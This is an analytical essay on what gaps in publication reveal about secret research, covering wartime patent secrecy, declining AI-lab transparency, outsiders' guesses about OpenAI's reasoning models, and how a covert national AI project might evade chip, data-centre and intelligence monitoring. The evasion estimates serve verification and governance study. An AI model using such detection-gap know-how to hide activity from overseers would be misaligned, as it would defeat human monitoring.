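A German who read American patents during the war would have had trouble noticing that secrecy orders were holding some back. At that time the patent office published nothing until it granted a patent, often years after the application, so the patents coming out in 1942 described inventions from before the war. Detection also depends on how many patents are missing. Suppose a category normally produces 200 patents a year, give or take about 14 by chance. A drop of 20 from secrecy orders would be hard to distinguish from chance, while a drop of 100 would be obvious, though the reader would still have to rule out that the inventors had joined the army.

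The release made the gap much easier to see. Each patent carries its original filing date, so a historian can look for patents filed in 1942 but granted much later and see which categories have unusually many. *Physical Review* left a similar record when it printed the plutonium papers in 1946 with the dates it had received them. A sudden batch of old work is therefore better evidence of past secrecy than the original gap was, but it comes too late to warn anyone.

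Gross found that the policy seemed to keep sensitive technology out of public view but also slowed later inventions that would have built on it. ITIF's *Fact of the Week* (2019), which draws on his study, reports that secret patents filed in 1945 received 15% more citations than those filed in 1940. One likely reason is that the 1940 inventions were hidden for longer, although the later ones may simply have been better.

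*The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross 2023), the published version of the research, also found that companies subject to the orders moved their patenting into other categories, and that this shift lasted until at least 1960. An analyst who saw those companies patenting little in a sensitive category in 1955 might have suspected that they were hiding something, when many had switched to other categories ten years earlier and not returned.

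Chinese law also allows the government to keep patents secret when they concern defence or national security, and outsiders don't see these in the ordinary records. The enormous count of Chinese AI patents therefore includes only those the government was willing to make public.

### What a secret Chinese project would change

Suppose, with invented numbers, that China moves into a secret project 500 AI researchers who together would have written 200 papers a year. That is 0.4% of the 46,000 papers that the AI Index attributes to China. Chance alone would move the total by about that much, and a year of growth at the world rate would add 2,900, so nobody could find the project by watching the national total.

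The drop is much easier to detect in a narrow topic. If Chinese groups normally publish 60 papers per half-year on training one model across several data centres, and the recruits wrote half of them, the count falls to 30. The probability of a drop that large by chance is less than one in 10,000. An analyst who had chosen the topic in advance could be confident that something had happened, but would still need to find out what.

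| Change in what China publishes | Ordinary causes | What would make it more informative |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer AI papers in total | Missing affiliations; a move to Chinese-language journals | Very little |
| Fewer AI patents | The end of subsidies; the 18-month delay | A fall in a few sensitive categories only |
| A company stops describing its methods | Protecting a commercial lead | State institutes stop at the same time |
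| A narrow topic goes quiet everywhere in China | The topic has gone out of fashion | Foreign groups keep publishing on it |
| Leading authors vanish from a topic | New jobs or new interests | They publish nothing on any subject, while their former students avoid the topic too |

Commercial secrecy is the hardest of these causes to separate from a government program, because both make companies hide their most valuable results first. It is also common. The share of papers at top AI conferences that acknowledge industry funding fell from 11% in 2020 to 9% in 2022, according to Gnewuch and Ruas, who suggest that companies may be using their own channels instead. Companies contributed to 19 of the 100 most cited AI papers of 2022 but only six of those of 2024, even as their share of notable new models kept growing. These figures are worldwide, and the declines are partly due to American companies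 publishing less, so a Chinese company that published less in the same years would have been following its competitors.

Universities and state institutes have less to gain from commercial secrecy than companies do, so it is more informative when they stop publishing. The best sign of a secret project would be several rival Chinese institutions ceasing to publish on a topic within a few months of each other, while they publish normally on neighbouring topics and work on the topic continues in other countries. If the topic had only gone out of fashion, researchers abroad would usually drop it too, and rivals rarely lose interest at the same time. But an official instruction not to publish would produce the same pattern without any secret project, as American physicists' own censorship of fission research did in 1940.

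### The export controls of October 2026

The Chinese government may be about to give such instructions. On 16 October 2026 it published a draft list of technologies whose export it would control. The list adds 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The controls would apply when a company deploys a model overseas that contains restricted technology, but companies could still sell foreigners access to a model over the internet.

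The draft proposes an outright export ban for some technologies. According to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), in the state-run Global Times, the ban would cover the core technologies of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and of agents that serve national defence, critical information infrastructure or core government work. The proposal is evidence that officials think such systems are important enough to protect, but it doesn't show that any particular system exists, since a government can ban the export of something it only expects to have.

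The ministries accepted comments on the draft until 15 November, according to China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology Amid US Trade Truce* (2026). But EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) reports that a requirement to register some transfers in advance took effect the day the draft came out. The commerce ministry describes the revision as routine and not directed at any country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026).

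The draft exempts technology that is already public through papers or open-source releases, and AsiaOne reports that open-source exports would get simpler licensing. These rules could either encourage or discourage publication. A company that wants to sell abroad without a licence has a reason to publish its methods before the final list takes effect. Once the list is in effect, the company may worry that a first paper on a listed technology counts as an export, and ask its lawyers or the ministry before submitting it. Cautious researchers might avoid the listed subjects.

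Both effects could happen one after the other, which would look very much like the start of a secret program. Suppose Chinese groups normally publish 100 papers a month on the listed technologies, and rush out 60 papers early to beat a deadline. Over the next three months they publish 240 instead of 300. A count that low would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 times, yet the amount of research hasn't changed. An analyst could avoid this mistake by averaging the counts before and after the deadline.

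If the controls make researchers more cautious, the drop won't reverse, and silence on the listed technologies will become weak evidence of anything else. Unlisted topics would then be more useful, because it would be harder to explain a sudden silence on a subject that the government hasn't said it wants to protect and that companies have no commercial reason to hide.

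## What the silence of AI companies reveals

New export rules may soon make Chinese researchers more cautious about publishing. American AI companies became more cautious years ago without such rules, and two OpenAI papers show how quickly they changed.

OpenAI described its language model GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (May 2020). The company listed eight versions, the largest with 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) in 96 layers. It gave the learning rate for each version, the type of chip, and the mixture of training text, including 60% filtered web pages and 3% Wikipedia. It even admitted that a bug had left some test questions in the training data and that retraining would have cost too much.

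An outsider could use these figures to estimate how much computation GPT-3 took to train. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for every token, which is a word or part of one. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so the total was about 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or 3 × 10^23 operations. Anyone who knew the price of chips could estimate the cost of reproducing the model, or of building one ten times as large.

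In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI gave no details of the model's size, hardware, training computation, data or training method, citing competition and safety. It was much more open about results. It reported that GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test takers, and that it had predicted some of GPT-4's performance from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation.

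A government with a secret weapons program usually hides the weapon itself. OpenAI, by contrast, wanted customers, so it advertised what GPT-4 could do and hid how the model was built. A new model from a frontier AI lab (a company or institute that develops the most capable AI models of its time) is usually a complete secret only between training and release. Outsiders who try to detect one are mostly trying to learn, some months early, what the company already plans to announce.

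### Nearly everyone discloses less

Other companies became more secretive too. Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances* reported in early 2024 that the top AI firms were asking employees to keep their accomplishments secret and, in some cases, to stop publishing research. Over the previous decade, these companies had attracted academics partly by promising to let them keep publishing.

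In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) adds that the rules included a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. Researchers found it particularly hard to publish work that exposed weaknesses in Google's products or revealed commercially valuable techniques. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing.

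*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest measure of the decline. It scores 13 companies on 100 questions about what each discloses, from its training data to its policy on whistleblowers. The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024. Amazon, Anthropic and Google lost between 2 and 6 points each, OpenAI lost 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37.

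Some of this fall comes from changes in the index. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the team made several questions stricter in 2025, but the average was still 4 points higher than in 2023. The team also added four companies, all of which scored in the bottom half. And 2024 may have been the unusual year, since the team had asked companies to write transparency reports, and many disclosed things in them that they had never made public.

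But some companies did stop disclosing information. The Israeli company AI21 Labs published its training computation, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 and withheld all three in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) notes that Meta released no technical report for its main model, Llama 4, and that Google was very late with the documents for Gemini 2.5. British lawmakers noticed the delay because Google had promised to release such documents. Outsiders rarely have a promise like this to compare a company's conduct against, and even here they could not infer a hidden model from the delay, because Gemini 2.5 was already on sale.

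The scores are also a poor guide to which company has the best technology. Midjourney, which makes image generators, and Elon Musk's xAI came last with 14 points each, and Mistral scored 18. Anthropic and OpenAI, which had stronger models than Midjourney or Mistral, scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues conclude that the differences mostly reflect how much each company cares about transparency. They suggest that the largest companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little reason to seek a high one.

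### The companies that never published

Many AI companies have no publication record that could decline. In a July 2026 preprint, the Stanford researcher John Ioannidis and his colleagues looked for scientific papers from all 317 private AI companies valued at more than $1 billion at some time between 1998 and 2025. They counted a paper only if its first or corresponding author was from the company. According to *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (许, 2026), an article in the newspaper China Science Daily, they found 2,077 papers, including 688 preprints. More than half of the companies had none. Together the companies produced about one in a thousand of the AI papers published in 2025.

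The study leaves out blog posts and technical reports that companies publish on their own websites. This is a serious gap, because many AI companies now announce their work this way instead of waiting months or years for peer review. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, which hosts open models, thinks the choice between a journal and a blog matters less than whether others get enough code, data or model weights to check the work. The study also covers only private companies, so it excludes Google, Meta and Microsoft.

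Still, the count limits how much an analyst can infer from this kind of silence. Very few companies can have a hidden breakthrough, so if more than half of all companies publish nothing, about half or more of those without a breakthrough must publish nothing. Even if every company with a breakthrough kept quiet, the likelihood ratio could be no higher than about 2. An analyst who gave a company a 5% chance of having a breakthrough could raise that to at most 10% after learning that it had never published a paper.

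The real ratio is probably closer to 1, because companies without breakthroughs also have good reasons to keep quiet. Nur Ahmed, who studies AI at the University of Arkansas, points out that a drug company can publish a finding and still protect it with a patent, while an AI company gains little by disclosing an advance. Google's researchers published the design behind today's language models in 2017. Google patented parts of it, but according to the ethicist Mohamed Abdalla, nobody pays Google to use it.

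Silence can also mean that a company has less than it claims. In 2015 Ioannidis was the first to publicly question the lack of peer-reviewed research from Theranos, a blood-testing company that turned out to be a fraud. He worries about AI companies for a similar reason, since nobody can check claims that the companies don't document.

A rough calculation suggests that silence is weaker evidence of a hidden breakthrough than of a company that can't do what it claims. Suppose 5% of companies have a hidden breakthrough, 20% can't do what they claim, and 75% are ordinary. If their chances of publishing nothing are 60%, 80% and 50% respectively, then 57% of all companies will be silent, which roughly fits the study. Among the silent companies, 5.3% have a breakthrough, barely more than the 5% among all companies, while the share that can't do what they claim rises from 20% to 28%.

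### One company, one subject

A change in what one company publishes on one subject can be more informative, provided that the company still publishes on other subjects and its rivals still publish on this one. Leading companies publish enough on some subjects to allow this comparison. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, examined 1,178 papers on safety and reliability by five leading AI companies and six American universities, and found that the companies increasingly studied how to align models with what people want and how to test them. If one of the five suddenly stopped publishing tests of a particular ability, people who follow the field would probably notice.

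It is hard to tell why an AI company has stopped publishing on a subject, because it may do so as soon as it thinks the subject is worth money. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the company has made a breakthrough, a 25% chance that it only thinks the subject is promising, and a 70% chance of neither. Suppose it would stop publishing 80% of the time after a breakthrough, 40% of the time if it only thought the subject was promising, and 5% of the time otherwise. If it then stops publishing, there is a 23% chance that it has made a breakthrough and a 57% chance that it only thinks the subject is promising.

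That result is useful evidence of a breakthrough, with a likelihood ratio of nearly 6, but the more modest explanation is still the best one. The missing fission papers of 1940 likewise showed that physicists took the possibility of a bomb seriously, well before anyone was building one.

An embargo makes short silences useless as evidence of secret work. If DeepMind delays its sensitive papers by six months, its publications on those subjects will drop when the rule begins and recover six months later, even if the research hasn't changed. After that, any new silence will take six months longer to appear, because papers already under embargo will still be coming out.

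Companies publish through very few people, so a few departures can change their baselines. OpenAI had about 4,500 employees when Ioannidis and his colleagues did their count, but only eight had five or more papers that met the study's standard. The company still accounted for nearly 40% of all citations in the study. If two of the eight changed jobs, a subject could disappear from OpenAI's output without anyone deciding to hide it.

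The paper on AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, had 29 named authors. By August 2026, 13 had left DeepMind, according to an analysis by the British company Zeki Data that Nolan reports. The Financial Times had reported in July that DeepMind had reassigned most of the original authors during the previous year. Some went to projects connected with Gemini, others to enzyme design, genomics, nuclear fusion or a sister company that develops drugs. Most of the authors had changed jobs, but someone who followed only their papers on protein structure might have suspected a secret biology project.

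Their new jobs were better evidence. In June 2026 John Jumper, who had shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, left for Anthropic, and two other AlphaFold researchers soon followed him. These moves suggest that Anthropic has plans in biology, though it may have just wanted three good engineers. Outsiders can follow such moves fairly well. Zeki uses public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies, although it probably misses some.

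### What outsiders guessed about OpenAI's reasoning models

OpenAI's reasoning models are a good test of these methods, because many people tried to guess what the company was doing before it announced them. A reasoning model works through a problem in a long series of written steps before it answers. OpenAI released a preview of the first one, o1, on 12 September 2024.

The first clue was the paper *Let's Verify Step by Step* (May 2023), in which Hunter Lightman and other OpenAI researchers trained a model to grade every step of a mathematical solution instead of only the final answer. They also released 800,000 graded steps. In July Noam Brown, who had built programs that played poker and the board game Diplomacy, announced he was joining OpenAI. He planned to make the methods behind those programs work much more generally.

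In November 2023, days after OpenAI's board dismissed and then reinstated its chief executive, Sam Altman, Reuters reported leaked claims that some researchers had warned the board about a powerful discovery. The discovery concerned a project called Q*, which could reportedly solve certain math problems at the level of grade-school students, though Reuters could not verify this.

Within days, outsiders had made some good guesses. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote that Q* was probably OpenAI's attempt to make language models plan, and that OpenAI had hired Brown to work on this. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, suggested that Q* searched through many lines of reasoning and graded each step, as in the May paper. In July 2024 Reuters reported that the project was now code-named Strawberry and was meant to improve reasoning.

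| Question | What outsiders could reasonably infer | What OpenAI announced in September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Mathematics and other reasoning in many steps | Mathematics, programming and science |
| Method | Reinforcement learning, with grading of steps and perhaps a search through alternatives | Reinforcement learning that taught the model to use a long chain of thought; few other details |
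| Ability | Grade-school mathematics in late 2023; little known after that | 83% on a qualifying exam for the International Mathematical Olympiad, against 13% for GPT-4o |

Outsiders got the subject right and the general method partly right. It is still unclear whether they were right about the search, since OpenAI did not explain the training in detail. DeepSeek published its own reasoning model in January 2025 and reported that its attempts at grading steps and searching through alternatives had not worked well. That counts somewhat against Lambert's guess, though OpenAI may have done things differently.

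They were much worse at predicting how good the model would be. A program that solves grade-school problems might be a minor curiosity or the start of something important, and the leak gave no good way to tell which. Some people decided that OpenAI had made a discovery dangerous enough to explain Altman's dismissal, but nothing about o1 supported that when it came out.

Missing papers played almost no part in these guesses, and they would not have helped. OpenAI's best-known earlier papers on mathematical reasoning came out in October 2021, February 2022 and May 2023. The next came out in July 2024 and was about training models to write easier-to-check solutions to grade-school problems. The 14-month gap after May 2023 was slightly shorter than the 15-month gap before it, so anyone who saw the second gap as a sign of a breakthrough should have expected one after the first gap too.

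The project's existence was not much of a secret either. LeCun wrote that nearly every top laboratory was working on planning, so an analyst could have given OpenAI a 90% chance of having such a project without any clue specific to OpenAI. The analyst needed evidence of whether the project was working. Brown's arrival was poor evidence of that, because companies also hire good people for projects that later fail. The leak was better evidence, since researchers don't often warn a board about a disappointing result, but it relied on unnamed people and a letter that Reuters had not seen.

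The leak also looks more convincing now than it did then, because a successful product followed. As with the early reports on Dimona, nobody seems to have counted the similar rumours that came to nothing.

### Weaknesses in encryption

In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that, while testing unreleased models in recent months, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the American government, restricted access to the findings, and decided not to publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

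The announcement followed a confusing week. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, give the order of events.

| Date | What the public could see |
|---|---|
| Late November | Rumours that AI models were close to solving P versus NP, a famous problem with consequences for encryption |
| 30 November | Anthropic reports that unreleased models found a theoretical attack on new encryption standards designed to resist quantum computers |
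| 2 December | The National Security Agency (NSA) calls for an immediate speed-up in moving to the new standards, and cites private disclosures from AI companies |
| The following days | Bitcoin plunges and shares in cybersecurity companies rise |
| 5 December | The joint statement |

The New York Times also reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and to limit further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). The joint statement doesn't mention a pause, but the companies did cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. A reader who didn't know about the NSA's request might have wondered who wanted to slow the research. But Goldwasser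 had published her argument that week, so the companies could also have been joining a public debate.

If neither the companies nor the NSA had mentioned AI discoveries, the absence of papers would have revealed almost nothing. Neither company was known for regularly publishing attacks on older forms of encryption, so there was no baseline against which to notice a drop. A company that tried to break a code with its models and failed would probably not have published that either.

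Anthropic's papers of 30 November would have been more useful to an outsider. They concerned lattice cryptography, the kind of mathematics behind some of the new standards. The obvious next question was what the same models could do to the older systems that most of the internet still uses. American physicists left a similar question unanswered in 1940 after they announced element 93. Months passed before that silence looked suspicious, whereas in this case the NSA spoke after two days. The companies also state that the weaknesses have nothing to do with the lattice papers, so an outsider who asked the question would have reached the right subject from an unrelated result.

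The NSA's advice was probably the best clue. The government had been urging organisations for years to change their encryption because of future quantum computers, so another reminder would have meant little, but this advice was suddenly urgent. Two days earlier, Anthropic had reported a theoretical attack on the new standards, which was a weak reason to be less eager to adopt them. The NSA responded by telling everyone to adopt them faster, so it probably knew of a worse problem with the old standards.

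That still would not have led an outsider to AI. The problem could have been unexpected progress on a quantum computer or a discovery by a foreign government's mathematicians. The NSA removed the doubt by citing what AI companies had told it. Without that sentence, the companies' behaviour might have given an outsider a clue. They are moving their systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027 instead of "several years out", and their critical systems will move sooner. Anyone who connects to a company's servers can check which encryption methods the servers offer. Two rival AI companies that rushed through the change together, well ahead of most banks, would have looked as if they had learned something.

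Investors were reacting to the same warnings as everyone else, so the market movements were not separate evidence. The rumours about P versus NP came close in that they pointed towards AI and encryption. But an answer to that problem might affect nearly all modern encryption, while the companies describe weaknesses in only some of it. As with Q*, people who passed on the rumours identified the subject better than they judged the size of the discovery.

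### What the announcement gave away

The companies' announcement of their silence also helped people who want to find the same weaknesses. The companies said that the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics rather than in particular programs, and that the new standards use different mathematics and don't share them. Those standards mainly replace public-key systems such as RSA, which let computers that have never communicated before agree on a secret key. The weaknesses are therefore probably in such systems, although the companies didn't name any.

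Rivals also learned that an AI model can find these weaknesses, and that two research groups did so independently. This makes it more likely that a third group with a similar model would succeed. A laboratory will also spend more on a problem if it knows there is a solution. Soviet physicists had the same advantage after 1945, because they knew that an atomic bomb could work. The companies acknowledge that laboratories outside the United States also do research. They presumably decided that the warning would help users more than the hint would help rivals.

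Withholding the discovery dates was sensible for the same reason. If outsiders knew that a model had found the weaknesses in, say, August, they could compare that model with the ones foreign companies have now and estimate how soon someone else would catch up.

It is harder to judge how dangerous the weaknesses are. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, reads the statement as strong evidence that no cryptographic disaster is imminent. The timetable partly supports this, since a company that knew of a practical attack today would hardly wait until 2027 to finish replacing its encryption. But the companies would not have brought the work forward by years, as Ma (2026) describes in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*, if they thought the weaknesses purely academic. Even if a working attack were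 ten years away, they would have reason to hurry, because an adversary can record encrypted messages now and read them once an attack becomes practical.

### Models that become known through their results

The joint statement also revealed that both companies have unreleased models good enough to find such flaws, as the summary of Constantin's *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (2026) notes. Companies now often reveal unreleased models by announcing what the models have done. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026), OpenAI reported in six papers dated 4 December that an internal model had disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology. Because OpenAI disclosed the model itself, nobody had to infer its existence from missing papers or missing people.

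A published result proves that a model of at least that ability existed by the date of the paper. Readers can infer little from it about how much more the model can do, since the company picks which results to publish. The absence of such results is weaker evidence. If companies with strong unreleased models usually show them off, a company that has published nothing impressive for a year is somewhat less likely to have one. A government project would have less reason to show anything.

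Companies also decide what to publish partly by how much harm it could do. A new result in topology endangers nobody, so OpenAI could publish it in the same week that it restricted its findings on encryption. Breit's committee sorted fission papers in much the same way. In both cases the harmless work shows how capable the researchers are. An outsider who wants to know what a company might be withholding about encryption can start with its models' published results in number theory, the branch of mathematics on which RSA depends.

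## Would a hidden national AI project be noticed?

A government with a secret AI model would have little reason to show off its results as companies do, so outsiders would have to look for the chips, buildings, electricity and people the project used. Most research on how well this would work comes from people who want to know whether the United States and China could trust each other to keep an agreement limiting AI.

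### With inspectors and without

Baker compared the problem with nuclear inspections and was fairly optimistic. He concluded that, with enough preparation, checking on AI models trained on thousands of specialised chips in data centers would be no harder than the work nuclear inspectors already do. Governments would first need a way to inspect chips without exposing the data on them, and an initial inspection system, even an incomplete one, that they could expand later. Nuclear inspections grew this way, from research reactors to every nuclear facility in a country.

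That conclusion is about what a treaty could achieve, so it doesn't cover a country that hasn't joined one. Even under the nuclear treaties, inspectors looking for undeclared sites rely on tips from national intelligence agencies, so someone usually has to notice something from outside first.

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, reviewed ten methods and grouped them by how much cooperation they need.

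| Cooperation needed | Methods |
|---|---|
| None from the suspected country | Satellite and infrared images, whistleblowers, monitoring of electricity use, customs records, financial records |
| Permission to enter | Inspections of data centers, chip factories and AI developers |
| Rules on how companies design chips | Chips that report their location, chips that report forbidden uses |

Without an agreement, only the first five are available. Economists have compared China's electricity use with its reported growth to check whether the growth was exaggerated, and an analyst could similarly use the power that reaches a data center to roughly estimate its computing. Wasil and colleagues warn that such estimates may reveal only large violations. As a precedent for whistleblowers, they cite a 2016 case against the bank Merrill Lynch in which three informants received $83 million, but an engineer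 who exposed a Chinese state secret could expect prison instead.

Wasil and colleagues think no single method is foolproof, but that several together could find projects that any one would miss. How well this works depends on whether the methods tend to miss the same projects. Suppose each of the five methods has a 30% chance of finding a hidden project. If they succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 83%. But suppose half of all projects are conspicuous, and each method has a 55% chance of finding a conspicuous project and a 5% chance of finding any other, independently of the other methods within each group. Each method still averages 30%, but the combined chance falls to 60%, and about four in five of the projects found are conspicuous.

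### How much could go missing

The most detailed numbers come from *AI 2040*, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in July 2026. Under its recommended policy, Plan A, the United States and China agree around 2030 to put nearly all AI chips in data centers that both can inspect. *AI 2040* therefore estimates how many chips China could keep back.

An analysis quoted in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A* supposes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal. It gives an 80% chance that the amount China could get without the United States having "unambiguous evidence" would be between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power. The median estimate was 1.5 million H100-equivalents, a unit based on a widely used Nvidia chip.

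Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a summary by a blogger who wrote small parts of the scenario, simplifies this to the claim that inspectors could account for 98.5% of existing chips. The missing 1.5% is close to the top of the original range, so it's cautious in one respect. But that range is a share of the world's computing, and the summary also applies it to China's own chips. If China had a tenth of the world's computing, 1.4% of the world's total would be 14% of China's.

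American analysts might also become suspicious long before they had unambiguous evidence. In replies to readers, one author wrote that a covert project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents would very likely be detected, though the team was less sure of this than of other parts of the plan. A critic in the same debate, who would rather dismantle the chip industry, put the chance that spies would discover a covert project at over 70%. These are informed judgments, with no record of past cases to check them against. *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain.

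The paper also expects a hidden project to need more than a decade to become decisive, because it would have so little computing power. It assumes that the world will have about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, with half used for AI research. Those 100 million are 200 times what a hidden project with 500,000 would have. If the project would take more than a decade, noticing it after four years, the typical delay for the nuclear programs, would still leave time to respond.

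### What smuggled chips suggest

Smuggling into China has been one real test of how well outsiders can track AI chips. The United States restricts exports of the most advanced ones to China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's total AI computing power.

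Indictments and investigative reporting account for nearly 300,000 smuggled chips, about 45% of the median estimate and less than a fifth of the highest one. So if a secret project needed several hundred thousand smuggled chips, investigators would probably find some of them. They would have more trouble telling these from chips bound for ordinary Chinese companies, which want them just as much. Finding a smuggled shipment is therefore almost no evidence of a secret national project, since its likelihood ratio is close to 1.

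### Compared with uranium

Ordinary business is the main reason why AI projects are harder to recognise than nuclear ones.

| Trace | Nuclear weapons program | Large AI project | Ordinary activity that looks similar to the AI project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised inputs | Uranium and plutonium | Advanced chips from a few factories | Companies buying the same chips in huge numbers |
| Buildings and power | Reactors or enrichment plants | Data centers using up to hundreds of megawatts | Commercial data centers |
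| Skilled people | Thousands of scientists and engineers | Perhaps hundreds of researchers, plus technicians and builders | Companies hiring the same researchers |
| Final test | An explosion | No visible event | None |

Nuclear inspectors concentrate on uranium and plutonium because, as Baker explains, getting enough of the right kind is the hardest step in making a bomb. Both are fairly rare and give off radiation. Advanced chips are similar in that few factories make them, so outsiders can estimate the total supply. But an order for AI chips is weaker evidence of a secret project than the Soviets' 1946 order for very pure calcium, because every large technology company wants the chips and hardly anyone except a reactor builder wanted calcium that pure.

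Large data centers are not hard to find, at least in the United States. beSpacific's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes how Epoch AI studied one Meta site using land-use maps, permits for gas turbines and pictures of cooling equipment. Epoch AI estimated that the site used 691 megawatts and had cost $18 billion so far. An H100 uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, so 500,000 of them would need about as much power as that site. Newer chips would need less power for the same work.

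Epoch AI cannot find some obscure data centers, and it acknowledges that the many sites below 100 megawatts could add up to a lot of computing. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports Epoch AI's warning that even a perfect analysis of a building may not reveal who uses it. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* treats satellite images as an independent check on existing lists of data centers, which vary in accuracy. Such images are good for checking whether a building exists, but a secret government project in a known commercial building would look like any other customer.

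China had built or announced more than 250 AI data centers by mid-2024, according to Strider and SCSP's *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025). Suppose exactly one of 250 sites contains a secret national project, and an analyst looks for a sign, such as military guards, that 90% of secret projects and 10% of ordinary data centers would show. About 25 ordinary sites would show it too, so a site with guards has only a 3.5% chance of being the secret one. Raising that chance to 75% would take three independent signs of this strength.

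A project with fewer people is less likely to leak, because any of them might talk. In 1945 American officials worried about leaks from the Manhattan Project's tens of thousands of former employees, according to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*. By contrast, the Hoover Institution's study of DeepSeek covered only about 200 researchers. If each person on a secret project had a one in 1,000 chance each year of revealing it to a foreign government, a project of 20,000 people would almost certainly leak in the first year. A project of 500 would have a 39% chance of leaking in the first year and a 78% chance within three years.

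A spy could also detect an AI project more easily than copy it, because reporting that a project exists doesn't require a good researcher's sense of which problems are promising. Soviet agents passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material from the Manhattan Project, but *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that this sense is very hard to steal.

Nuclear programs are also harder to hide because a test explosion confirms that they exist. About 300 sensor stations around the world now monitor for the sound and airborne traces of such tests. In 1949, the United States corrected its estimates of the Soviet program within weeks of a single test. An AI model produces no comparable signal when it finishes training. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* lists this among the first differences between the two technologies. It also casts doubt on the common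 assumption that great powers will be able to see when a rival is close to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly everything.

### Could rivals see enough to act?

This doubt is central to a dispute about deterrence. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that a country would sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let the rival gain permanent dominance, and that the threat of sabotage could keep every country from seeking it. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, and it works only if countries can tell what their rivals are doing.

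Jason Ross Arnold thinks a hidden national AI project would often go unnoticed. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), he argues that chips, computing power and data centers are unreliable measures of progress, because progress also comes from better algorithms, new model designs and more efficient learning from data. Satellites can't photograph any of these. He adds that a breakthrough might come too fast for intelligence agencies to react, and that watching many laboratories at once would strain them. More spying could also raise tensions, since an agent sent to measure a rival's progress can steal its methods.

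His main example is DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025, which cost much less to develop than leading American models and surprised senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations. The example supports his point that chips are a poor guide to ability, but it's a weak example of progress that leaves no traces, because DeepSeek had published a technical report on the underlying model in December 2024. As with the early reports on Dimona, people had access to the information but didn't appreciate its importance.

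The problem is more serious if better algorithms can replace large amounts of computing. One participant in the *AI 2040* debate estimated that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale, in which case a project with few chips would gain little from new ideas. Another thought researchers would probably find a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. If they did, counting chips would be almost useless, and so would the estimate that a hidden project needs more than a decade.

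Arnold is also right that errors in both directions are dangerous. He imagines American analysts who see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake it for a race to superintelligence. He also imagines them missing a powerful new model design. A simple calculation shows how fear of a miss produces false alarms. Let P be the probability that a rival's project is a real threat, M the harm from ignoring a real one, and A the harm from attacking a harmless one. Ignoring other costs, an attack seems worthwhile when:

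P × M > (1 − P) × A

If missing a real project is nine times as bad as attacking a harmless target, a government would attack whenever it thought the probability of a real project was above 10%. If it attacked targets at 11%, almost nine in ten would be harmless. If sabotage stopped a real project only half the time, the threshold would rise to 18%. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* questions whether sabotage would reliably stop a project, and also objects that nobody has defined limits on AI development that outsiders could monitor.

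In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to critics that capable states would probably threaten any AI project they "perceived" as an imminent threat to their survival. That may well be true, and it makes accurate perception more important, because an ordinary data center that looked threatening would be in danger too.

### The military complex near Beijing

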